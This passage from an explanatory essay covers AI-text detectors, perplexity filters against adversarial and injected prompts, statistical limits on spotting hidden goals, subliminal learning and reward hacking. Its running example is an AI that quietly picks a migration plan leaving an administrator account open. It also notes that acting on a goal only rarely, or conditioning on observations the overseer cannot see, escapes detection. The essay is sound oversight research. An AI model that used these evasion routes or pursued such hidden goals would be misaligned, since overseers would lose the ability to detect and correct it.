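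Mitchell and colleagues report that this raised the average AUROC on news articles from 0.83 to 0.97. On articles by GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, the best earlier method scored 0.81 and DetectGPT scored 0.95. The gain on stories was much smaller, from 0.95 to 0.97. Scoring 100 rewrites of every text is slow, so *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) replaced the whole-text rewrites with a comparison at each token, using the model's probabilities for that token position.

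Binoculars uses two closely related language models and needs no rewrites. In the standard version, the models are Falcon-7B and the same model after further training to follow instructions.

1. One model computes the text's log-perplexity.
2. At every position in the text, each model also gives a probability to every possible next token. The detector calculates the average surprisal, under one model, of tokens drawn from the other's predictions. This is the cross-perplexity, an estimate of how surprising a machine's choices would be in that context.
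3. The score is the log-perplexity divided by the cross-perplexity. Below 0.901, the detector calls the text machine-written.

The capybara text had a log-perplexity of 2.20 (in natural logarithms) and a Binoculars score of 0.73, which implies a cross-perplexity of about 3.0. The passage was surprising, but less so than one would expect a machine's choices to be at those points. Human texts score about 1 on average. In tests by Hans and colleagues, Binoculars detected over 90% of texts by ChatGPT and several other models while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000.

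This score divides one logarithm by another, so it is not a likelihood ratio in the sense used so far. None of the guarantees about 2^-b apply to it.

Hans and colleagues also fed Binoculars random sequences of tokens. These scored about 1.35 on average, further from the machine range than normal human writing, so the detector confidently labelled them human. That is reasonable for a machine-text detector, because language models almost never produce such sequences, but it means that the least probable text is the most easily labelled human.

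### The size of the scoring model

An overseer with a weak reference model needs it to be able to score a stronger model's text. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) tested 23 scoring models on text from 15 others, using DetectGPT's method of comparing a text's likelihood with that of rewritten versions. Each test set had 300 human texts and 300 machine texts, each generated from the first 20 tokens of a human one.

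The smallest models did best at detection on average. On text by ChatGPT, OPT-125M, with 125 million parameters, had an AUROC of 0.81. OPT-6.7B, which is from the same family and more than 50 times as large, had 0.58, and GPT-J-6B had 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Scoring models also did better partway through training than at the end.

Large models fit human writing closely, so they give it a high likelihood. They give a lower likelihood to text from smaller models. Machine text was mostly about as likely as human text, or less likely, under OPT-6.7B, but consistently more likely under OPT-125M. Whether machine text is more probable than human text therefore depends on the model that scores the text as well as the model that wrote it.

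This looks encouraging for a weak reference, but smaller scoring models are not always better. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) measures how a text's perplexity changes when its parts are shuffled. When its developers replaced the scoring model GPT-Neo with the smaller and older GPT-2, the false-alarm rate rose by 6 percentage points, and detection got worse on disguised and non-English texts. GPT-2's training data was also less varied and mostly in English, so size may not be the cause. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars works best when its two models are very close in ability, so the best scorer seems to depend on the test. Mireshghallah and colleagues also tried no scorer above 6.7 billion parameters, and the strongest generator they tested was the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

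### False alarms and recent error rates

These detectors flag predictable text, so they can mistake predictable human writing for machine output. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which commercial detectors wrongly marked 48% to 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. People writing in a second language probably rely more on common words and stock phrases. But on a similar set of essays, Binoculars was right 99.67% of the time, both on the originals and on versions with corrected grammar.

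The detector did worse on famous texts. It classified three of eleven as machine-written, and the US Constitution had the most machine-like score, 0.76. The Constitution appears so often in training data that language models can reproduce it word for word. Its score correctly indicates that a model could easily have produced the text, but it is wrong to conclude from this that a model wrote it.

The 2^-b limit on false alarms does not cover human writers, who do not follow any one distribution, so researchers have to measure the false-alarm rate for each group of writers.

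In recent independent tests, likelihood scores did worse than detectors trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked seven detectors by an overall quality score. Pangram and GPTZero, both commercial trained detectors, came first and second with scores of 0.982 and 0.909. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which use likelihood scores, were in the lower group.

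In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used detectors to estimate that about 24% of web pages were AI-written in August 2026. To estimate false alarms for each kind of page, they assumed that almost all pages from before 2022 were written by humans. An open version of Pangram had fewer false alarms than Binoculars on government and university sites but more on commercial ones. Binoculars caught only 15% of non-English AI-written text in a benchmark test, so the researchers used it only on English pages.

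The trained detectors now make very few errors on clear cases. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts by recent AI models, and neither made a mistake. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5% could still flag none of 200 human texts. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, in which Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English and caught 97% of fully AI-written ones. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram's developer.

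Desai and colleagues also asked general-purpose models who had written each text. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the AI-written texts too, with one false alarm. This approach barely worked in 2024, when GPT-4o correctly identified who had written the prose 55% of the time on a smaller sample. These models are given no likelihood scores, and they can explain their answers by quoting from the text.

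Mixed authorship is harder to judge. Claude Fable 5.2 judged the prose correctly 81% of the time when an AI had written up or polished human ideas, compared with at least 96% for the other combinations of human and AI work. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT. False alarms were rare when only the verdict "AI" counted, but GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose about tenfold when its "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts counted too.

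### Prompts found by automated search

High surprisal reveals one kind of optimization. Some attacks on language models use a program to search for a string of tokens that makes the target model misbehave. If the search optimizes only for that effect, nothing keeps the string readable. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) notes that such strings are typically gibberish, with high perplexity under models of about 7 billion parameters. A filter can therefore reject any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold.

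Averaging over a whole prompt may hide a short string of gibberish. If a 500-token prompt contains 20 gibberish tokens at 15 bits each and 480 ordinary tokens at 3 bits each, its average is only 3.5 bits per token. A version of the filter that averages over short windows would find a stretch averaging 15 bits per token.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested this defence against instructions planted in material the model reads. The filter worked extremely well against an automated search that produced unreadable strings. But optimized text can also be fluent, and the filter did poorly against attacks that people could read.

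The filter also risks stopping innocent prompts, because code, web links and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. Even a typing error can matter. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the perplexity of three short sentences under GPT-2:

| Sentence | Perplexity | Average surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 | 7.1 |
| This film is bad | 237 | 7.9 |
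| This film is goodd | 1,045 | 10.0 |

The extra letter adds far more surprisal than reversing the meaning does. "Baseline Defenses" calls a perplexity filter heavy-handed when used alone.

### From detecting a source to measuring selection

The hospital in the earlier example already knows that an AI system wrote its migration plan. A detector that confirms this with 97% accuracy doesn't help the hospital distinguish an honest system's plan from one chosen for the sake of the old administrator account, because both come from an AI. According to Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 could name the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but knowing the company doesn't explain why the system preferred one working plan to another.

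The developers of Pangram, which detects AI writing, can collect as many correctly labelled human and AI texts as they like. For a detector of hidden goals, the labelled examples would have to come from systems that researchers had deliberately built to have such goals, and these might not resemble real cases. Li and colleagues ran a small experiment relevant to this problem. They trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with a third category, "other", whose examples were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans into "other", since they are similar to cups, but it could not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the first two categories.

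The scores also don't count bits of selection. An AUROC describes how well two groups separate, and a Binoculars score of 0.73 can't be converted into a number of rejected alternatives. Perplexity comes closest because it is computed from surprisal, but it doesn't measure how much searching went into a string. Twenty tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 have a surprisal of 312 bits under a uniform reference. If a program tries ten million such strings and keeps the one that best manipulates a model, that string also has a surprisal of 312 bits. The search has applied about 23 bits of selection, but the overseer would need to know what the program was looking for to measure them.

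## What one output cannot reveal and many outputs can

Plan 417 has 10 bits of surprisal whether it comes from the system that selects for leaving the old administrator account open or from the one that picks at random. The two systems differ only in what else they might have returned. No score that depends only on the document can distinguish them, because identical documents get identical scores.

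The hospital can learn more by asking again. A system that picks at random among the 64 working plans has a 1 in 64 chance of returning plan 417 a second time, while the other system is certain to. Five identical answers would be strong evidence against random picking, which would produce four repeats only about once in 17 million tries. The overseer doesn't have to guess in advance which plan the system favours, or notice what is wrong with it. But the system that always returns the alphabetically first plan would repeat itself too, so repetition doesn't reveal the reason for the choice.

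A preference can be much weaker than this. Suppose every migration plan must move either the pharmacy's or the laboratory's records first, and both orders work equally well. The reference picks each order half the time. The system has a hidden reason to start with the pharmacy, and does so 57% of the time.

### The limit for a single output

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that holds for every detector, however clever. It depends on the total variation distance between two sources, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outputs. Plans that start with the pharmacy have probability 0.57 under the system and 0.50 under the reference, so the distance T is 0.07. The argument has three steps:

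1. A detector with a fixed threshold flags some set of outputs. Its detection rate is the system's probability of landing in that set, and its false-alarm rate is the reference's. The first can exceed the second by at most T.
2. The detection rate also can't exceed 1. On a graph of detection rate against false-alarm rate, the detector's curve therefore stays below a line that starts at T, rises at 45 degrees and flattens out at 1.
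3. The area under that line is 1/2 + T − T²/2, so no detector can have a higher AUROC.

For the hospital, the limit is 0.57, barely better than guessing. A detector that catches 90% of cases with a 1% false alarm rate needs a distance of at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues expected AI writing to become harder to tell from human writing as language models improved. To estimate the distance between web text and the output of four GPT-2 models, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The distance fell as the models got larger. However, the best recent detectors catch 97% of AI-written texts with almost no false alarms, which is possible only if the distance on such texts is about 0.97 or more, so the two kinds of writing evidently haven't converged. But the theorem covers any two sources, and the output of an honest AI system may be much closer to that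 of a slightly biased one than either is to human writing.

### How many outputs are enough

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a detector often has more than one text to work with. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read all its posts. If the posts are independent, we can treat n of them as one long output, and the total variation distance between two sources' distributions over such outputs approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The best detector multiplies the likelihood ratios of the individual posts. The number of posts required is proportional to 1/T², where T is the distance for a single post, so halving T quadruples the number.

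In one experiment, a simple word-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.73 with one text and 0.97 with two from the same source. This jump is suspiciously large, because if the classifier's scores followed bell curves, combining two independent texts would raise 0.73 only to about 0.81. The training set was also rebuilt from pairs of texts, which may account for some of the difference.

Stein's lemma gives a more exact rate. If the overseer fixes the false-alarm rate and uses the best test, the miss rate after n independent outputs shrinks roughly as e^(−nD), where D is the KL divergence in nats, averaged over the reference's outputs instead of the system's. The two averages are nearly equal for sources this close. In the pharmacy example, D is about 0.01. A 1% miss rate requires nD to reach ln 100, or about 4.6, so the overseer needs about 460 plans.

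The lemma applies as n grows very large, so 460 is somewhat too low. Among 460 plans, an unbiased system would start with the pharmacy about 230 times and the biased one about 262 times, with a standard deviation of about 11 in both cases. If the overseer accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, the miss rate is still about 8%. Reducing the miss rate to 1% takes about 800 plans, or 1,100 if the false-alarm rate also has to be 1%.

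These figures assume that the overseer knows which preference to look for. If not, the overseer can subtract the length of each goal's description from the evidence for it, as before. The overseer makes this deduction only once, while evidence accumulates with every output, so with enough outputs the evidence can exceed the deduction. Suppose it takes 150 bits to describe the goal of leaving an old administrator account open. A system that always does so gains 4 bits per migration over a random choice among the working plans. One plan provides too little evidence to offset the description, but 40 independent migrations provide 160 bits. That leaves 10 bits after the deduction, which random choice would reach less than once in 1,000 tries. For a preference as weak as the pharmacy one, it would take more than 10,000 plans to offset a 150-bit description.

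Pooling outputs works poorly if the system rarely acts on its hidden goal. Suppose it deliberately returns plan 417 in one request out of 10,000 and otherwise picks at random among the working plans. By Stein's lemma, detecting this with a 1% miss rate takes about 15 million plans. The hospital, which wants to move its records once, will never have that many. Pooling also provides less evidence when outputs depend on one another. Chakraborty and colleagues show that more texts are needed when those on the same topic are correlated. In the extreme case, ten copies of a plan provide no more evidence than one.

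### Estimates based on earlier human writing

Researchers have used large collections of documents to estimate the share of AI-assisted text without judging any single document. They compare the collections with human writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, studied peer reviews, the reports that researchers write on one another's papers. They assumed that sentences come from a mixture (1 − α)P + αQ, where P is human writing, Q is AI writing and α is the share they wanted to know:

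1. They estimated P from about 40,000 reviews submitted to ICLR, an AI conference, between 2018 and 2022.
2. They estimated Q by giving a language model papers along with the conference's reviewing instructions.
3. To keep the calculation manageable, they recorded only which adjectives appeared in each sentence. "Meticulous", for example, became about 35 times as common in ICLR's 2024 reviews.
4. They chose the α that made the new reviews most probable.

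On test mixtures of known composition, the estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points. The most accurate method that classified texts individually and counted the results was off by up to 11.2 percentage points.

| Conference | Estimated AI share before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP | no data | 16.9% |

The estimated shares of AI text from before ChatGPT's release should be close to zero, so they indicate the size of the error. Liang and colleagues found no significant rise in the estimated share, α, in reviews for the Nature journals. Using ChatGPT to correct typing errors and grammar hardly changed α, but using it to expand notes into a full review raised it, so a high α doesn't mean the reviewers left the judgment to the AI.

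This method needs a model of Q, and the answer can depend on how the researchers prompt the AI that supplies it. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) avoids the need for such a model by adapting the idea of excess mortality, which compares deaths in an epidemic with the number expected from earlier years. Using 15.1 million biomedical abstracts, the paper extends each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how many abstracts would contain it in 2024.

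"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted. "Potential", a much more common word, appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts, so at least that share had probably been processed with a language model. Kobak and colleagues also counted abstracts containing at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rare words gave an excess of 13.6% and a set of ten common words gave 13.4%, and they used the average, 13.5%, as their final lower bound. The same calculation with four words for COVID-19 gave 6.9% for 2021. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applied the method to engineering abstracts and estimated 15.3% for 2024 and 26.9% for 2025.

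Those figures were far too low as estimates of total use, as Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) explain in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. Let h be the share of human-written papers that contain a certain word, a the share of AI-assisted papers that contain it, and β the share of papers that are AI-assisted. The word's observed frequency is then q = (1 − β)h + βa, which gives β = (q − h)/(a − h). Nobody can observe a, but it can't exceed 1, so β is at least (q − h)/(1 − h). The earlier method used only q − h, which is smaller.

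For example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33% expected from the trend. The simple excess is 17 percentage points, but the better bound is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. If the set of words is so large that nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of them, a is close to 1 and the bound is close to the true share. In simulations, the bound was within 2 percentage points of the true share.

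Holzwarth and colleagues estimated from 1.2 million open-access papers that AI assisted with 31% of abstracts in 2024 and 68% in December 2025. For full texts, the December figure was 89%. A paper counts if AI helped with any part of it, so this doesn't mean that AI wrote 89% of the text.

All these estimates depend on an assumption about how people would have written without AI. Extending the 2018 to 2022 trend in a straight line becomes less reliable every year, since people may pick up words from AI text or start to avoid them. Holzwarth and colleagues think both effects are small compared with direct AI editing, and their results roughly agree with surveys of scientists. Data from before ChatGPT give some idea of the ordinary error. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), the largest excess for any single word was between 0.9 and 1.4 percentage points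 in each year from 2020 to 2022.

Individual detectors have become accurate enough to give population figures too. The detector Pangram classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and none of those from 2022, according to its maker's report, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025). In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the same detector classified 52.2% of ICML 2026 reviews as human-written where the rules banned language models, and 37.0% where they allowed limited help. In an anonymous survey, only 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model. Those who broke the rule may have been less willing to answer or to admit it, and the detector may have made mistakes.

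An overseer looking for hidden goals could use these methods by comparing outputs with the reference generator's text instead of the older human writing. But a clear statistical trace may again come from a habit. There is no evidence, for example, that any system writes "delves" in pursuit of a goal.

### Patterns that no feasible model can learn

The sample sizes above assume that the overseer can compute the likelihood ratio. For some sources this is practically impossible, even though their outputs are very far from random.

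A cryptographic pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key into a long string that no feasible program can tell apart from coin flips. Suppose the key has 256 bits and the string has a million. At most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings can appear, so the source's KL divergence from uniform randomness is about 999,744 bits. An observer with unlimited computing power could identify the source from a single string. The string's randomness deficiency is almost as high as the divergence, because a short program containing the key can print the string.

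Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, asks what a model learns from such strings. The theorem covers any model of feasible size that can compute the probability of a string and never gives any string an absurdly small one, which is roughly true of language models. If the model fits the pseudorandom strings at least as well as the uniform distribution does, it must itself be almost exactly uniform. The proof goes as follows:

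1. For each string, take the model's surprisal minus the surprisal under the uniform distribution.
2. Averaged over pseudorandom strings, this difference is zero or negative, because the model fits them at least as well as the uniform distribution does.
3. Averaged over truly random strings, it equals the KL divergence of the uniform distribution from the model, so it can't be negative.
4. The model can compute the difference for any string. If the two averages were noticeably different, the model would give us a feasible way to tell pseudorandom strings from random ones, which contradicts the definition of the generator.
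5. Both averages are therefore almost zero, and so is the divergence in step 3.

A weak reference trained on these strings would assign them about a million bits of surprisal on average, as it would for a million coin flips. More data from the same generator would not change this. The result assumes that secure pseudorandom generators exist, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved.

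Fortnow also describes a pattern that a model could represent but that training can't find in general. Each training example is an encrypted string followed by the original. A model with the key stored in its weights could decrypt the first half and predict the second half exactly. But a training method that could find the key from the examples would break the cipher. An overseer may therefore be unable to train a reference to recognize a pattern, even if the reference is large enough to represent it.

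In theory, a system's outputs can carry information that no statistical test can detect. A ratio cap's guarantee about rare harmful outputs still holds then, because it doesn't depend on detection.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that one ordinary language model can pass a trait to another through training data that looks harmless and seems unrelated to the trait.

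Researchers told the model GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They then trained a fresh copy of the model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Training on numbers from a copy that had no instructions about owls did not have this effect.

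The same thing happened with other animals and with more serious traits. One "teacher" model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the rest still gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. The effect also occurred when students trained on code or written reasoning instead of numbers.

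The transfer of the trait depended on the two models having the same starting point. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not pass the trait to Qwen2.5, a model from a different developer. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If teacher and student begin with the same weights and the teacher has moved a small step away from them, then a small step of training on the teacher's outputs can't move the student in the opposite direction. In general it moves the student closer to the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. In a small demonstration, a student network was trained only to imitate some of the teacher's outputs, other than its digit predictions, on images of random noise. The student then recognized handwritten digits with over 50% accuracy, although it had seen no digits or digit labels in training.

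Later work looked for the part of the data that carries the trait. Zur and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that some tokens are entangled, so that making "owl" more probable also makes certain numbers more probable. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that transfer can occur without such general entanglement. They traced it to a small share of tokens, where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly stopped the transfer, and in many cases rewording the prompts did too.

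These results are a problem for an overseer who inspects outputs one at a time. Cloud and colleagues tried to detect the traits by prompting language models to classify the data and by showing a model many examples at once, but neither method worked reliably. A typical list of numbers from the owl-loving teacher would probably have an ordinary surprisal under almost any reference.

Subliminal learning does leave a statistical trace. Students of the owl-loving teacher ended up different from students of the ordinary one, and only their data differed, so the two sets of numbers must have come from different distributions. If the difference were only 0.01 nats per list, 10,000 independent lists would supply about 100 nats of evidence, far more than the best test needs. Someone with access to both teachers could calculate the likelihood ratio directly, and would probably find most of the evidence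 in the tokens that Schrodi and colleagues identified. An overseer who had only an unrelated small model as the reference, and didn't know that owls were involved, would find the difference much harder to detect.

The teacher also didn't select its numbers for their effect on the student, as far as anyone knows. The trait spread as a by-product of how the two models were related. Even a perfect measure of selection could therefore have scored these lists low, though training on them changed the student's behaviour.

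## Why a few bits can have large effects

*Measuring Optimization Power* describes a switch that decides whether the world survives. You don't know whether it is set to 0 or 1, but you can force it to 1. A random setting would be right half the time, so this takes one bit of selection. Yudkowsky used the example to make a point about physics. Removing one bit of uncertainty from the switch adds a bit somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat, but people care only about the switch.

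Now suppose the hospital's migration plan includes a random 20-character password for the new servers. If each character can be any of 94 symbols, the password has 131 bits of surprisal. Any other random password would have worked just as well, so the choice makes no difference to the hospital. The number of bits in a choice is thus a poor guide to its causal impact, meaning how much it changes what happens in the world.

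### Bits as a multiplier

The ratio-cap theorem limits harm only relative to the reference. Under a cap of b bits, the system can cause a given harm at most 2^b times as often as the reference does.

| How often the reference causes the harm | Most that a 1-bit cap allows | Most that a 10-bit cap allows | Bits needed to make the harm certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Always | Always | 1 |
| 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 | Always | 4 |
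| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | Always | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 500 million | About 1 in a million | 30 |

If the reference causes a harm with probability p, a system capped at 1 bit can raise that probability by at most p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. This limit is highest when p is one half, where a single bit can raise the probability of harm by 50 percentage points, from 50% to 100%.

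A reference that sets Yudkowsky's switch at random destroys the world half the time, so it violates the theorem's first premise, that the reference rarely causes harm. Tightening the cap to a tenth of a bit hardly helps, because the chance of destruction can still reach 54%, and the reference alone accounts for 50 points of that.

A reference can also be safe on average but dangerous in one situation. Suppose half of the reference's migration plans pause the nightly backup, which does no harm unless a disk fails that night. Disks fail on one night in 10,000, so the reference loses records once in 20,000 migrations. A system that can tell when a disk is about to fail could pause the backup on exactly those nights. On such a night, 1 bit is enough to make the loss certain. Over all nights, the rate of loss only doubles, which is consistent with the theorem.

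### Butterfly effects and unlimited costs

The theorem's first premise is harder to defend if the costs include every later consequence of an output. Taylor discussed this problem as "butterfly effects". Sending the hospital's plan a minute later disturbs the air slightly, which may eventually determine where a hurricane forms. If one in ten of the reference's plans would lead to a hurricane hitting a particular city next year, the reference "causes" a disaster 10% of the time.

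If the system can't identify which plans lead to the hurricane, the risk stays at 10% however many bits it uses. If it could, 3.3 bits would be enough to make the hurricane certain. The hospital needs a cap of at least 4 bits to get reliable work, so the cap would not protect the city.

No known system can forecast this well. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses pinball to show how chaos limits control. The ball's path is so sensitive to small differences that neither a person nor an AI can plan far ahead, though an AI could still beat people by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board. The overseer might therefore count only the harms that the system could foresee, but a system more capable than the overseer may foresee more than the overseer expects. In a discussion of side effects, one commenter warned that AI systems, unlike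 people, might be able to cause butterfly effects on purpose.

The bound of 2^b × ε is useful only if the reference's average loss ε is finite and the overseer can estimate it well. If losses have no upper limit, either condition can fail. Suppose the reference causes a loss of 2 units half the time, 4 units a quarter of the time, 8 units an eighth of the time, and so on. Each possible loss adds one unit to the average, so the average is infinite and no cap on b gives a bound. Even a finite average can be impossible to measure. A loss of ten trillion units with a probability of one in a billion adds 10,000 units to ε, yet a test of a million outputs would miss it 99.9% of the time.

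A ratio cap also can't stop a system from dropping a rare helpful action, such as the backup repairs that one engineer in 100 makes in the earlier example. Dropping them entirely produces a KL divergence of only about 0.01 bits.

### What observation adds to control

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, treat control as a way to reduce uncertainty about the state of a system. They measure the uncertainty by entropy, the average surprisal of the state. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the system, and a closed-loop controller looks first. Their theorem is

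entropy removed with looking ≤ most entropy removable without looking + I,

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the controller's observation provides about the state. Each bit of observation can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

In their example, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the controller can leave it alone or flip it. Without looking, neither action helps, because the state is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 afterwards. A look provides one bit. The controller can then flip the state whenever it is 1, which makes it 0 every time and removes exactly one bit of entropy. (Yudkowsky's switch needs no look, because the operation there forces it to 1 from either setting.)

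An overseer could miss the optimization in the same example. Suppose that flipping a switch is disastrous on half of all days and not flipping it is disastrous on the rest. The reference flips it with probability 1/2 each day. A system that can detect which kind of day it is, and always chooses the disastrous action, also flips the switch on half of all days. An overseer who only counts flips will find a likelihood ratio of 1, or zero bits, but given what the system observed each day, the ratio for its action is 2, or one bit. The cap must therefore apply to the system's behaviour in each situation it can distinguish, and the overseer may not know what the system has observed.

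Touchette and Lloyd also apply their theorem to chaotic systems, where small uncertainties grow. If uncertainty about the state grows by one bit per step, a controller must observe at least one bit per step to stop it from growing. Similarly, if errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, using a deliberate butterfly effect to steer a storm 60 days ahead would take roughly 30 extra bits of precision about today's weather, which means measuring it about a billion times as precisely.

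The theorem concerns uncertainty and does not account for the value of outcomes. For example, a switch fixed at "destroy" has as little entropy as one fixed at "survive". *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a broad class of cost functions. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves controllers that remember or learn to future work.

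Wentworth asked whether a similar limit applies to steering, so that observing N more bits would allow at most N more bits of optimization. To measure the optimization, he imagined giving the system a random goal and counting how many bits of it someone could recover from the outcome. A password lock is a counterexample. The system submits a guess at a random 50-bit password, along with a million-bit message. If the guess is right, the message becomes the outcome. Otherwise, the outcome is all zeros. Without the password, a guess succeeds about once in 10^15 tries, so the system steers the outcome by about a billionth of a bit on average. After observing the password's 50 bits, it steers the outcome by a million bits.

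This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd. Without the password, the outcome is almost certain to be all zeros, so there is hardly any entropy to remove. The password increases the number of outcomes the system can choose between. Another writer pointed out that the system also needs information about how the lock works, and the lock must already exist. The same is true of the hospital's password, which has no effect on the patients until an outsider learns it. After that, an email containing 131 bits could expose every record on the servers.

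### Bits lost over a distance

Wentworth also proved a limit on distant effects. An output affects something nearby, which affects something further away, and so on. The reference and the system have different distributions over outputs, which lead to different distributions at every later stage. The KL divergence between the two can't increase from one stage to the next:

1. Take two neighbouring stages together. Their joint divergence equals the divergence at the earlier stage plus the average divergence at the later stage once the earlier one is known.
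2. The second term is zero if the world responds to an output in the same way whichever source wrote it.
3. The joint divergence also equals the divergence at the later stage plus the average divergence at the earlier stage once the later one is known. This last term can't be negative.
4. The divergence at the later stage is therefore at most the divergence at the earlier one.

A system that always returns plan 417 has a divergence of 10 bits. The old administrator account is left open in 4 of the reference's 1,024 plans and in every plan the system returns, so the divergence for the state of the account is 8 bits. Suppose thieves break in half the time if the account is open and one time in 1,000 if it is closed. The chance of a break-in is then about 0.3% under the reference and 50% under the system, a divergence of 3.2 bits. The divergence falls at each stage from plan to account to break-in,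 while the consequences become more serious.

One reviewer recognized the result as a version of the second law of thermodynamics found in a standard information theory textbook, and illustrated it with the example that rooms don't stay tidy.

Other readers questioned how much the limit rules out. One imagined an online game that accepts 10,000 on-or-off inputs per second, so that a player makes 36 million bits of choices in an hour. Any outcome the player can guarantee must have a probability of at least 1 in 2^36,000,000 under random inputs, a limit that excludes very little.

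Another reader suggested that a few lines of code, sent to a remote server, might start a superintelligent AI that then rearranged the world. If the code is 1,000 bits long and the reference is random bits, the divergence is at most 1,000 bits at every later stage. Counting arrangements of atoms, as with the Toyota Corolla, would give the result a far higher score. The two numbers differ because the reference already has a 1 in 2^1,000 chance of sending the same code, and the world's response to that code produces the rearrangement. Wentworth replied that the sender couldn't choose the AI's goal without using more bits. That is correct, but it offers little reassurance if most of the goals such an AI might have are harmful.

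The second step of the proof can also fail in practice. Hospital staff might check every line of a small reference model's plan but run the capable system's plan without reading it. The same bad plan would then do more damage coming from the capable system, and neither Wentworth's limit nor the ratio-cap theorem covers that extra damage. The overseer should therefore estimate how often the reference's plans would cause harm if staff handled them exactly as they would handle the capable system's.

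### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

In a long task, small differences between the system's actions and the reference's can lead to situations that the reference rarely reaches. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) show this in *Correlated Proxies* with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The system decides how much insulin to give, and its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. One system they trained tended to give slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

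Laidlaw and colleagues penalize divergence in the occupancy measure, which records how often a system visits each state and takes each action there. They call a proxy reward "r-correlated" if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference visits. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimized for such a proxy achieves less true reward than the reference. In traffic control, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, but a system that maximizes it may have self-driving cars block the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving freely.

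They prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (g − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r,

where g is the gain in proxy reward. Both gains are relative to the reference and measured in standard deviations under it. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average likelihood ratio of the visited states and actions, minus one. Suppose r is 0.8 and g is 0.9. If χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.4 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is about −0.4, and the guarantee of an improvement is gone. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, describes the same trade-off: the weaker the correlation, the closer the system has to stay to the reference.

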